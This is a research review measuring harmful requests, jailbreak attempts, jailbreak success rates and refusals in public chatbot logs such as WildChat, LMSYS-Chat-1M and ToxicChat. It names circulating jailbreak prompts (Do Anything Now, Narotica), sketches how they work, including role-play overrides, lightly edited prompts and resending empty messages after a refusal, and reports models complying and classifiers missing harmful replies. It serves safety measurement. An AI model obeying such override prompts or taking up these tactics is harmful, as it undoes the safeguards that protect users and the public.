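The release post gives a toxicity rate of 7.18%, or about eight more toxic messages than in the paper. *Granite Guardian* (2024) and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), two papers about safety classifiers, both use a test set from a later version of the dataset (0124), in which 362 of 2,853 messages, or 12.7%, are harmful.

The Breeze Guard paper counts a message as harmful if it has either the toxicity or the jailbreak label, and its test set includes only messages labeled by people. Leaving out the automatically cleared messages accounts for nearly all of the difference. Lin and colleagues had split their 10,166 messages into equal training and test halves, and 362 out of 5,083 is again 7.1% (own calculation). The 12.7% is correct for the benchmark but is a poor measure of how often users of the Vicuna demo wrote harmful messages.

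The match also suggests that any label revisions in version 0124 had little effect on the total, though changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.

### The CourtGuard audit

Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard to judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy. One language model argues that the reply is dangerous, another defends it, and a third decides. All three work from relevant passages of the MLCommons policy and OpenAI's usage policies. To find out why CourtGuard disagreed with labels in existing datasets, the researchers had three people review the disagreements. They changed a label only if all three reviewers agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. In a sample of 270 ToxicChat items, they changed 39 labels (14.44%).

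This isn't an error rate for ToxicChat, because jailbreak attempts make up a third of the sample (90 items) but less than 2% of the full dataset. The reviewers also looked only at disagreements between CourtGuard and the original annotators, so they couldn't find mistakes both had made. Because they were evaluating CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labeling the items from scratch, that reasoning may have influenced their decisions.

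The audit also differs from ToxicChat in what it labels. ToxicChat's labels apply to the user's message, whereas under the MLCommons summary, judges evaluate only the reply and treat the message as context. If a user asks for a racist joke and the chatbot declines, the message is toxic by ToxicChat's definition and the exchange is safe by CourtGuard's, and both labels are correct.

CourtGuard handles most refusals automatically. To save money, it skips the debate and marks any reply containing an explicit refusal phrase as safe. This shortcut fails when a reply begins with a refusal but then gives the harmful instructions. Suleymanov and colleagues found replies like this in HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots.

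They give three main reasons for the changes in ToxicChat:

- Some items had an empty or missing reply, which can't help anyone cause harm.
- Combining ToxicChat's two labels into a single verdict created conflicts, especially where the chatbot had refused a jailbreak attempt.
- Sexual content and harassment produced many borderline cases, partly because MLCommons and OpenAI have different rules on sexual content.

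The paper doesn't list the 39 changed items, but the classifiers' accuracy and F1 scores before and after the audit imply that about 90 of the 270 items originally counted as unsafe, and between 70 and 80 did afterward. Roughly 25 to 30 of the changes must therefore have been from unsafe to safe (own calculation). Refusals and empty replies would produce this pattern.

Those changes don't affect a count of harmful requests, because a request is the same whether or not the chatbot fulfills it. Only the borderline cases cast doubt on the original judgment of the user's message. The audit therefore gives little reason to revise the 7.1% figure.

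### Security and privacy requests in WildChat

Kim and colleagues studied what people ask chatbots about digital security and privacy. They used language models to find the relevant prompts, and two researchers then sorted a sample by hand. The following table shows how they derived a count of harmful requests from WildChat.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 3.2 million |
| English conversations | 1.6 million |
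| Unique user prompts in them | 2.3 million |
| Prompts of up to 7,000 characters, without known jailbreak openings | 1.7 million |
| Prompts about security or privacy | 14,727 |
| Sample of 50 prompts from each of nine topics | 450 |
| Harmful or offensive requests | 31 (6.9%) |

The researchers excluded conversations flagged as toxic, and their total of 3.2 million matches the size of the WildChat release without flagged conversations. The 6.9% therefore includes only requests that both moderation tools missed. The length limit and the removal of jailbreak openings excluded more of the messages most likely to be harmful.

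The sampling may have pushed the figure up. The researchers sampled 50 prompts from every topic, although they found 4,847 prompts about network security and only 336 about online harassment. If harmful requests are more common in the smaller topics, the sample overstates the share of harmful requests among all security and privacy prompts.

The definition is also broad. Of the 31 requests, nine targeted individuals, nine targeted computer systems and six targeted online platforms. The remaining seven involved preparing for harmful acts, justifying them or avoiding the consequences. In one of the platform requests, a user asked how to open a browser's private mode on a device where their organization had disabled it, a request that many policies would allow.

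The researchers put attempts to get information about the chatbot's own system, such as its access keys, in a separate group. Counting these 27 attempts as harmful would raise the share from 6.9% to 12.9% (own calculation), but some were innocent, such as a question about whether the chatbot learns from its conversations.

If 6.9% of all 14,727 security and privacy prompts were harmful, that would be only about 1,000 requests, or 0.06% of the 1.7 million prompts that the researchers searched (own calculation). This is a rough estimate for one subject in a filtered dataset, and it leaves out hate speech, explicit content, weapons and most other kinds of harmful request.

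Kim and colleagues also used language models as judges, but to score replies rather than requests. The judges sometimes disagreed even when they had the same checklist. In ten replies from Llama 4, an open-weight model, to prompts about getting around platform restrictions, GPT 5.5 marked five as giving help that the checklist ruled out, Gemini 3.1 marked three, and Claude 4.7 marked one. A harmful-request rate from a single LLM judge could similarly depend on which model is used.

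### Overall rates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Nobody appears to have published an overall rate of harmful requests for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M based on an LLM judge and a stated policy. Kireyev used WildGuard to label refusals in conversations from both datasets. WildGuard also classifies whether requests are harmful, so similar runs could supply the missing rate if the sample came from a release that still includes flagged conversations. The *sharetrawl* collection has harm labels, but it covers only conversations that users chose to publish.

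The closest substitute for a human-judged rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M is ToxicChat's 7.1%, which is based on messages from the same website. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 4.03% of English opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two figures cover different periods and mostly different messages, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much the tool missed.

The LLM judge that Gupta and colleagues used to study fiction labeled about 10% of the English conversations in the 2024 WildChat release, which includes flagged conversations, as sexually explicit. A policy like the one in *Jagged Judges* would count all of these as harmful, while a policy that permits explicit fiction would count only about 1% of the English conversations (own rough calculation).

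Both figures leave out nonsexual harmful requests, so neither is a full harmful-request rate. Some conversations may also have become explicit only because of the chatbot's reply. Some explicit fiction, such as stories that sexualize children, would break almost any policy.

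## Jailbreak attempts: definitions and shares

Published figures for jailbreak attempts range from under 1% to about 5% of conversations. One study counted copies of well-known prompts, one relied on human readers, and two used moderation tool scores. None of them counted every message written to make a model drop its restrictions.

### Jailbreak attempts and harmful requests

Jailbreak attempts are defined by their method, and harmful requests by what they ask for. Asking in one plain sentence how to make a bomb is a harmful request but not a jailbreak attempt. Pasting in a long role-play prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore its rules is a jailbreak attempt, even if the user then asks for something harmless, such as the chatbot's favorite film.

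Most messages neither try to bypass the model's rules nor ask for content that many policies prohibit, but many jailbreak prompts do both. Narotica, the best-known example in WildChat, tells the model that its rules no longer apply and asks for sexually explicit stories.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many who had tried jailbreaking did so to explore the chatbot's boundaries, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give. Of the 168 men who had tried it, 85 gave information as a reason, the least common of the three.

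The survey counted 228 people who had tried a jailbreak, about a quarter of the chatbot users in its sample (own calculation). Jailbreak attempts could still make up a very small share of conversations, because someone who tried once out of curiosity counts as much as someone who tries every day.

### Copies of known prompts

The strictest count comes from WildChat. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many users pasted in jailbreak prompts circulating on social media, and counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared. The last column was calculated for this report.

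| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

More users tried Do Anything Now than any other prompt, but the 211 users of Narotica account for 40% of all uses. Users are counted by IP address. The user counts add up to 1,297, or about 0.6% of the addresses in the dataset, but the true number is lower if some users tried several prompts (own calculation).

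The seven prompts have 9,845 uses in total, but the paper doesn't state whether a use is a message or a conversation. The prompts appear in at most about 0.95% of WildChat's conversations, which is the share if every use was in a different conversation. The total equals 0.37% of the dataset's message-reply pairs (own calculation).

Both percentages are based on the whole published dataset, but the counts may cover only part of it. An early draft by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *(InThe)WildChat*, reports the same counts for only 652,139 conversations, compared with 1,039,785 in the published dataset. The team probably didn't recount when the dataset grew. Based on the draft's smaller dataset, the shares would be up to 1.5% of conversations and 0.6% of message-and-reply pairs (own calculation).

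Almost everything this method counts should be a real jailbreak attempt, since few people paste in such a prompt by accident. But it misses every jailbreak prompt that users wrote themselves. It also covers only seven prompts, whereas Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere by the end of 2023.

A search for copies may also miss edited versions if it requires a close match. Users had good reason to edit jailbreak prompts, since small changes could restore some of their effect. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI had made ChatGPT more resistant to known prompts, changing 5% of the words in the most effective ones made them work much more often.

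Prompt-sharing sites and lists of tactics mined from chat logs show how people try to jailbreak models, but not what share of conversations include an attempt. Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts among the 15,140 prompts they collected (9.3%), but this percentage depends on which sites they searched. All 225 prompts from one source, a Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking, counted as jailbreaks.

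### The claim that copied prompts caused most unsafe use

The abstract of the early WildChat draft attributes most of the potentially unsafe use in the dataset to people trying to jailbreak the model with prompts posted online. Zhao and colleagues presented an even earlier version, with 570,000 conversations, at the machine learning conference ICLR, and its abstract made the same claim. The abstract of the published paper no longer includes it.

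The draft gives no count that directly supports the claim, but its other figures allow a rough check. At least one of the two moderation tools flagged 10.82% of user messages, or about 178,000. The 9,845 uses of the seven prompts equal 5.5% of that number (own calculation).

The seven prompts' actual share of flagged messages could be larger, because a single jailbreak prompt can start a long explicit story in which the tools flag many messages. The prompts would account for half of the flagged messages if each use produced about nine of them (own calculation), but the average conversation in the draft has only 2.5 user messages.

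Copied prompts outside the top seven could also have contributed. If each use produced one flagged message, reaching half would take almost 300 more prompts, each used as often as the seventh on the list (own calculation). The counts make the claim look unlikely but don't disprove it, because some mixture of long stories and lesser-known prompts could still make it true. A simpler explanation for much of the flagged text is that people asked for explicit stories, which they can do without a jailbreak prompt. Fiction makes up about 71% of the flagged English conversations in the 2024 release.

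### Human judgment in ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues gave ToxicChat a separate jailbreak label for messages in which the user deliberately tries to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, using text that may seem harmless. They applied it to 1.75% of the opening messages, or about 178 of 10,166. Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate could be between about 1.5% and 2.0% (own calculation).

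Human readers can recognize a jailbreak prompt that nobody has shared online, while a search for copies of known prompts would miss it. This may be one reason ToxicChat's rate is higher than WildChat's, but the two datasets also differ in their users, models and dates. ToxicChat covers only the first two weeks of the Vicuna demo, when many visitors were probably testing what the chatbot would do.

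Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a special case of toxic input, so their definition excludes tricks with a harmless goal, which the general meaning of a jailbreak attempt includes. If every jailbreak message also has the toxicity label, as the definition implies, jailbreaks make up about a quarter of the toxic messages (own calculation). The rest would be ordinary harmful requests and offensive messages.

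ToxicChat also leaves out everything after the opening message, including attempts to get around a refusal. Kireyev measured how common these attempts are in 13 samples of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat conversations whose opening messages had at least a slight moderation score. An LLM judge classified users' next messages after a refusal. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as personas, manipulation or threats. When the chatbot had complied, only 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics.

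The 20% is a share of users who continued after a refusal. Only 3,046 of about 22,200 refused conversations continued, so at most 2.7% of refusals led directly to a jailbreak-style message (own calculation).

More of these messages may have followed compliant replies than refusals, because compliant replies were much more common. In Kireyev's largest sample, of GPT-4 Turbo conversations, the model complied 30,467 times, and 36% to 41% of those users wrote again. If 6.5% of those who wrote again used jailbreak-style tactics, there were more than 700 cases, compared with at most about 600 after refusals in all 13 samples combined (own calculation). Some of the 700 may be ordinary role-play, since the judge's category includes playing a persona. But checking only reactions to refusals would probably miss many attempts, as would checking only opening messages.

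### Flagged user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" whenever it contains a flagged user message. The seven models they list account for 63% of the dataset. Of the 631,386 conversations with these models, 27,503, or 4.4%, were attempts (own calculation). The rate ranges from 2.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22.8% for Vicuna-33B.

ToxicChat's labels can be used to test how well a flag identifies jailbreak attempts. The percentages that Lin and colleagues report imply that OpenAI's tool flagged nine of the 86 jailbreak messages in the human-labeled part of their test set, and roughly 50 messages there in total. As a jailbreak detector, the tool therefore had a recall of about 10% and a precision of about 18% (own calculation).

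The demo's input filter may have lowered the measured recall, and a later version of the tool might perform better. Even so, these numbers give little reason to treat 4.4% as an estimate of how often people tried to jailbreak a model. False alarms raise the figure and misses lower it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Many of the counted conversations also involved Vicuna or Alpaca, which had few restrictions to get around. Users could often get an explicit story from either model just by asking, so calling such a request a jailbreak attempt overstates the restrictions they faced.

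### Why Vicuna-33B has such a high rate

Vicuna-33B accounts for only 5% of the conversations with the seven models but 26% of the "attempts", and without it the overall rate falls from 4.4% to 3.4% (own calculation).

Repeated text is one possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues warn that they didn't remove duplicate or similar prompts from these counts. They also found groups of messages that follow a common template, and suspect that people used scripts to submit them in batches. A single script sending explicit prompts to Vicuna-33B could add thousands of messages to the count of jailbreak attempts.

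Duplicates could explain the whole difference in rates between Vicuna-33B and the other six models only if about 6,200 of Vicuna-33B's 7,083 flagged conversations (88%) were surplus copies (own calculation). Across the English data, 37.4% of flagged user messages are exact copies of earlier ones. Removing that share of Vicuna-33B's flagged conversations would still leave its rate at about 16% (own calculation).

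Kireyev estimated how refusals affected whether users kept chatting, and checked whether near-identical opening messages made the estimates less certain than they seemed. Grouping these messages together left the margin of error unchanged for Vicuna-33B, but more than tripled it in a WildChat sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, where people often resubmitted prompts almost word for word. The Vicuna-33B result fits better with people writing many different risky prompts than with people sending a few templates over and over. This is only indirect evidence, because duplicates widen the margin only if the users who sent them behaved alike.

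The difference between the models already appears in the opening messages. Kireyev found moderation scores above 0.01, a low threshold, in 34.2% of English opening messages to Vicuna-33B and 10.2% of those to Vicuna-13B. The second-highest share among the nine LMSYS models in the study was 19.9%, for the base version of Llama-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot.

The flagged Vicuna-33B conversations were also unusually uniform in subject. Zheng and colleagues' category counts appear to describe conversations in which the model's replies were flagged. Sexual content appears in 93% of these for Vicuna-33B, compared with 81% for Vicuna-13B and 62% for Alpaca-13B (own calculation). This is consistent with Vicuna-33B attracting people who wanted explicit stories, whether a few heavy users or a few hundred people.

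### Toxicity scores in a pool of six datasets

The largest count comes from Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They combined 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets and sorted them by toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and mostly Detoxify for the rest.

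| User's side | Chatbot's side | Class | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Unsuccessful jailbreak | 73,941 |
| Not toxic | Either | Normal | 2,114,400 |

The two jailbreak classes add up to 110,229 conversations, or 5.0% of the total (own calculation). Together they contain exactly the conversations in which the user's text was toxic, so the 5.0% is the share of conversations in which that text scored above the threshold.

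The sorting rule doesn't match the paper's definition. Creo and colleagues define jailbreaking as any conversation that results in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. They used outcomes because intent is hard to measure in real conversations. Under this definition there can be no unsuccessful jailbreaks, yet these make up two thirds of their total. The definition would also include conversations in which a polite user gets a toxic reply, but the sorting rule classes those as normal.

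The paper doesn't report how many such conversations there are, so the share that are jailbreaks by its own definition is unknown. It would be at least 1.6%, the share of conversations in which both sides were toxic (own calculation). It could be much higher, but it would still leave out harmful replies written in neutral language, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon.

The 5.0% is only weak confirmation of the 4.4% from LMSYS-Chat-1M because the two figures aren't independent. LMSYS-Chat-1M makes up 45% of the pool behind the 5.0%, and both methods depend on a moderation tool's score for the user's text. WildChat makes up another 45% of the pool, and the remaining 10% comes from ShareGPT, the volunteer project Open Assistant, and events at the hacker conference DEF CON where people were invited to find flaws in language models.

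The DEF CON conversations probably don't inflate the figure much, since they are only 3.5% of the pool. Creo and colleagues read a sample of them, along with some from ShareGPT, and found that most weren't jailbreak attempts. Many users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do. A skilled attacker who avoided offensive language would also count as normal.

The classification also affects the paper's main finding, that jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations. Creo and colleagues compared the three classes on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses, and found negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons. But these comparisons are between toxic and non-toxic conversations. They could hide a real difference in complexity, because the method counts a blunt request for a racist joke as a jailbreak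 and an elaborate role-play prompt in clean language as normal.

Shen and colleagues found that prompts people explicitly share as jailbreaks average 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts they collected. Shared prompts are probably more polished than what most people type, so this doesn't show that the typical jailbreak attempt is long. But the difference suggests that the similarity Creo and colleagues found may reflect toxic language more than jailbreaking.

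### Two messages under the four definitions

Two hypothetical requests from the start of this section show how far the definitions diverge. In the first, a user asks in one calm sentence how to make a bomb. In the second, a user wants to know the chatbot's favorite film. The chatbot normally replies that it has no preferences, so the user first pastes in a role-play prompt that tells it to ignore its rules.

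| Definition | Does the bomb question count? | Does the film prompt count? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a known prompt (WildChat) | No | Only if the role-play text is one of the seven |
| Human judgment (ToxicChat) | No, although it would probably count as toxic | Probably not, because the goal is harmless |
| Any flagged user message (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | Only if the tool flags the wording | Only if the tool flags the wording |
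| Toxicity scores (Creo and colleagues) | Only if the user's text scores above 0.5 | Only if the user's text scores above 0.5 |

In the ordinary sense of the term, the film prompt is a jailbreak attempt and the bomb question isn't. Only the search for known prompts reliably classifies both correctly, and only if the film prompt is one of the seven it searches for. ToxicChat's definition correctly excludes the bomb question but probably excludes the film prompt too.

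Under the other two definitions, the result depends on vocabulary. The first user's question may count as a jailbreak attempt if the user adds a few violent threats, even though the user still hasn't tried to trick the chatbot. Deleting some swear words from the second user's role-play text may mean it no longer counts, although the trick is the same.

The chatbot's reply can also lead Creo and colleagues' rule to misclassify a conversation. If the chatbot calmly explains how to make the bomb, the prompt and reply could both score below 0.5 for toxicity, and the rule would class the conversation as normal. If the role-play text scores above 0.5 and the chatbot drops its usual answer and names a film, the jailbreak has worked, but the rule would class it as unsuccessful because the reply isn't toxic.

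## How often jailbreak attempts succeeded

Most published success rates come from one test, which counts an attempt as successful if a moderation classifier flags the chatbot's reply. Zhao and colleagues applied it to WildChat, and Zheng and colleagues to LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test is practical to run on a million conversations, but its result depends on how the reply is worded, not on whether the user got something the model was supposed to withhold.

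### Errors in the flagged-reply test

The test misses some successes. A jailbreak prompt may only give the chatbot a role and leave the real request for the next message. If the chatbot accepts the role and asks what the user wants to know, the prompt has worked, but the reply contains nothing to flag. Dangerous technical help can also go unflagged if the wording is neutral. As Zhao and colleagues describe it in their early draft, OpenAI's tool in 2023 had categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for fraud or hacking.

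Other replies, such as a refusal that quotes the request, can trigger a flag without helping the user. *GuidedBench* (2025), a study of how evaluators misjudge jailbreaks, describes replies that only rephrase the harmful question and others that agree at first and then refuse.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the choice of test. The researchers used five attack methods to put 200 harmful requests to four models, and five graduate students judged the replies by majority vote. A reply counted as a success only if it gave detailed, workable guidance on the original request. The averages below cover all 20 combinations of attack and model (own calculation).

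| Test | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2% |
| Human judges | 11% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 39% |
| No known refusal phrase in the reply | 70% |

The moderation tool found fewer than a fifth of the successes that people did. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) also compared automated evaluators with human scores, and the moderation tool was the only one that systematically underestimated jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that LLM evaluation methods differed substantially in how well they matched human labels, even when they used the same judge model. The methods that broke the question into parts matched them better.

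These studies don't show that WildChat's success rates are five times too low. Liu and colleagues used requests such as bomb-making instructions, whereas most flagged text in WildChat is sexual content, which OpenAI's tool was built to detect. Zhao and colleagues also counted a reply as a success if either that tool or Detoxify flagged it, which catches more successes but also produces more false alarms.

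### The seven known prompts in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues report a success rate for each of the seven copied prompts they counted. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Prompt | Success rate | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| JailMommy | 71.16% | 195 |
| NsfwGPT | 68.34% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 65.91% | 582 |
| Narotica | 61.82% | 2,413 |
| 4chan user | 60.78% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 38.42% | 137 |
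| Do Anything Now | 15.83% | 370 |

Weighted by use, the seven prompts succeeded about 52% of the time, or 63% without Do Anything Now (own calculation).

The early draft's abstract gives a higher success rate, more than 70%, for jailbreak prompts posted online. Only JailMommy reaches that rate, and it accounts for less than 3% of the uses (own calculation). The published abstract no longer includes the figure.

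Like the counts, the rates probably cover only the draft's data, which end on 9 November 2023. If so, they include GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 but almost nothing from GPT-4 Turbo.

Do Anything Now had the most users of the seven but succeeded least often, possibly because it was so well known. OpenAI made ChatGPT more resistant to known prompts and could easily find one that was widely shared on social media.

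This gap could also come from the flagged-reply test. Narotica is a request for explicit stories, with a space for the opening scene, so a compliant first reply will usually contain something to flag. Do Anything Now mainly describes a persona, which a model can adopt without writing anything that would be flagged. Counting the refusals among the unflagged replies would show how much of the gap comes from the test.

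Users' habits probably widened the gap. People tend to keep using a prompt that works, so Narotica's users may have used it so often because it succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate per use understates how often persistent users succeeded. Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and then work. Kireyev found a WildChat user who sent the same Do Anything Now prompt twice in one month, and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused it once and answered it once. If each try had an independent 15.83% chance of success, someone who sent the prompt four times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (own calculation).

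In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

Repeating a request can work without any jailbreak prompt, which makes it harder to tell what the prompt contributed. Ten conversations in Kireyev's GPT-4 Turbo sample open with an identical request for fan fiction about hypnosis. The model refused nine times and complied once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends trying the original request on the same model as many times as the attack is tried. Zhao and colleagues make no such comparison, so some of Narotica's successes may be stories that the model would have written in response to the original request alone.

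### Flagged replies by model in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a "success" if it contains a flagged chatbot message. The third column below divides the number of these conversations by the number with a flagged user message (own calculation). The last column is from a separate test in which they gave six models the same 50 jailbreak conversations.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged reply | Ratio to conversations with a flagged user message | Success rate on 50 fixed conversations |
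|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 6,721 | 95% | Not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | 13,463 | 85% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 2,112 | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 109 | 30% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 18 | 23% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 53 | 6% | 16% |

The ratio of successes to attempts isn't strictly a success rate, because a conversation can count as a success without counting as an attempt. If a politely worded request gets an explicit story, for example, the reply may be flagged when no user message is. The ratio could therefore in principle exceed 100%.

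Flagged replies to unflagged messages seem fairly common. In the small LMSYS sample that Zhao and colleagues checked, flagged chatbot turns outnumbered flagged user turns, so at least a quarter of the flagged replies must have followed an unflagged message (own calculation). Some of those conversations may contain a flagged user message elsewhere.

The ratio also compares models that received different requests. Vicuna-33B's 95% mostly shows that a model with few restrictions wrote the explicit stories its users requested, whether or not they used a jailbreak.

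The test with 50 fixed conversations removes this problem. Zheng and colleagues took the "top 5 attempts" from each of 10 models and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the replies. The models came out in nearly the same order as in the logs, but their results were closer together. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over GPT-4 disappeared, which suggests that much of the lead came from differences in the requests the two models had received.

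Because the test is small, it separates models with safety training from those without it better than it ranks the models within each group. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 22% to 48% for GPT-4 and 8% to 29% for Llama-2-13B-chat (own calculation). The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the top five attempts. If they chose the most extreme ones, the results don't show how often a typical attempt worked.

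Creo and colleagues avoid one flaw of the LMSYS ratio because their rule requires toxic text from both the user and the chatbot in the same conversation. Their counts give a success rate of 33%, compared with 82% for the seven LMSYS models combined (own calculation). The gap may reflect the safety training of the ChatGPT models in WildChat and Detoxify's tendency to flag users more often than chatbots.

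### The change in June 2023

In WildChat, the moderation tools flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns in April and May 2023. The share of flagged chatbot turns dropped sharply after June and stayed below the users' share. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June.

Creo and colleagues found the same drop in WildChat, while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about level. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which pairs random replies from two periods and takes the share of pairs in which the later reply is more toxic minus the share in which it is less toxic. For June, it was −0.217, the largest change in the data but a modest one on a scale from −1 to 1. Both papers studied the same conversations, so this confirms the first team's measurement but doesn't show that the drop also happened on other services.

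The totals from OpenAI's tool fit this account. The draft, which covers April to November 2023, has about 93 flagged chatbot turns for every 100 flagged user turns. The turns added for the published dataset, presumably mostly from later months, have about 70 per 100 (own calculation, assuming the published dataset contains all of the draft's turns).

The update may not be the only cause. WildChat's GPT-4 service was suspended in July, which removed GPT-4's replies from the data just as the new version of GPT-3.5 arrived. Creo and colleagues found that user toxicity was nearly unchanged, which suggests that people with explicit requests did not leave along with GPT-4. They may have moved to the GPT-3.5 service, and GPT-3.5 may have complied with their requests less often than GPT-4 did. Comparing only GPT-3.5 conversations from before and after the update would separate the two explanations.

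The steady user toxicity also counts against Zhao and colleagues' suggestion, in the early draft, that users write fewer toxic messages when a chatbot refuses them. If this effect were strong, user toxicity should have fallen noticeably after June.

The drop is across all chatbot replies, not only replies to jailbreak prompts. It still suggests that the seven prompts worked more often in an earlier period than in a later one, and that their success rates combine the two. Researchers could use WildChat's timestamps to calculate a separate rate for each period.

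### Newer models

All these success rates describe older models. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and apparently so do all the replies behind WildChat's rates for the seven prompts. Sending the logged prompts to current models would show how many still work, but nobody appears to have published an overall rate from such a test.

One of the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, uses 749 adversarial prompts drawn from both real chatbot conversations and synthetic data. The result combines the two sources, so it isn't a success rate for prompts from real conversations alone.

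Most recent tests use attacks that researchers selected or generated. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tried each attack in several configurations on three models and kept those that succeeded most often. This makes the test demanding, but its results probably overstate how often a prompt copied from social media works.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four kinds of attack. Fixed templates, the kind most similar to WildChat's copied prompts, were the least successful, working in under 3% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and under 0.5% against Claude Fable 5. These rates are far below WildChat's 52%, but the requests and the test of success were different. In the red-team study, an attack succeeded only if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

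## How often chatbots refused

A refusal is a chatbot reply that declines the user's request, either because of policy or because the chatbot can't do what was asked. Published refusal rates for WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Chatbot Arena range from under 1% to about 22% of replies. Part of that range is due to differences between models, and much of the rest is due to which prompts were chosen and how refusals were identified.

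### Kinds of refusal

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, distinguishes ethical refusals from technical ones. A refusal is ethical if the chatbot declines on grounds of policy, such as when asked how to hack a computer, and technical if it lacks the ability, such as when asked for today's gold price without access to live data. Pasch counts a reply that gives both reasons as ethical. Disclaimers are a separate category, in which the chatbot adds a warning or admits a limitation but still attempts the task, for example by discouraging gambling and then supplying the betting formula.

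*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into finer categories. A chatbot may refuse without giving a reason, say it can't help, cite its own rules, or condemn the request as harmful or illegal. It may also comply in part, providing a recognizable part of what the user wanted. Some refusals contain no refusal phrase because the chatbot changes the subject or offers something safer. Li and colleagues judge a reply by what it provides, since models sometimes say they won't answer and then answer anyway.

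The *Beam Model Technical Report* has a separate label, "pivoted", for replies that don't fulfill the request but give substantive help with something else, such as safety advice. Its researchers collected three human labels for each of 600 replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.6 for the full set of labels and 0.8 after they merged refusals with pivots. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a reply was a refusal or a pivot.

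The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot", but this misses some refusals and counts some answers as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a search with a count by two LLM judges, which includes a refusal only when both judges agree. For GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, the refusal rate is 32.8% by phrase search and 20.9% by the judges' count. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the rates are 7.0% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase search, but less than twice as often by the judges' count.

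Some requests never get a reply from the model because the provider's filter stops them first. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If a conversation log omits blocked requests, its refusal rate covers only the refusals the model wrote.

### Refusals and harmful requests

Pasch measured how common each kind of refusal is in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of replies. The data consist of 99,876 replies from 49,938 comparisons in which the user sent a single message.

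| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% |

Together, the two kinds of refusal make up 5.9% of replies, and more than half of these refusals are technical (own calculation). Counting disclaimers as refusals would raise the share to 12.8%.

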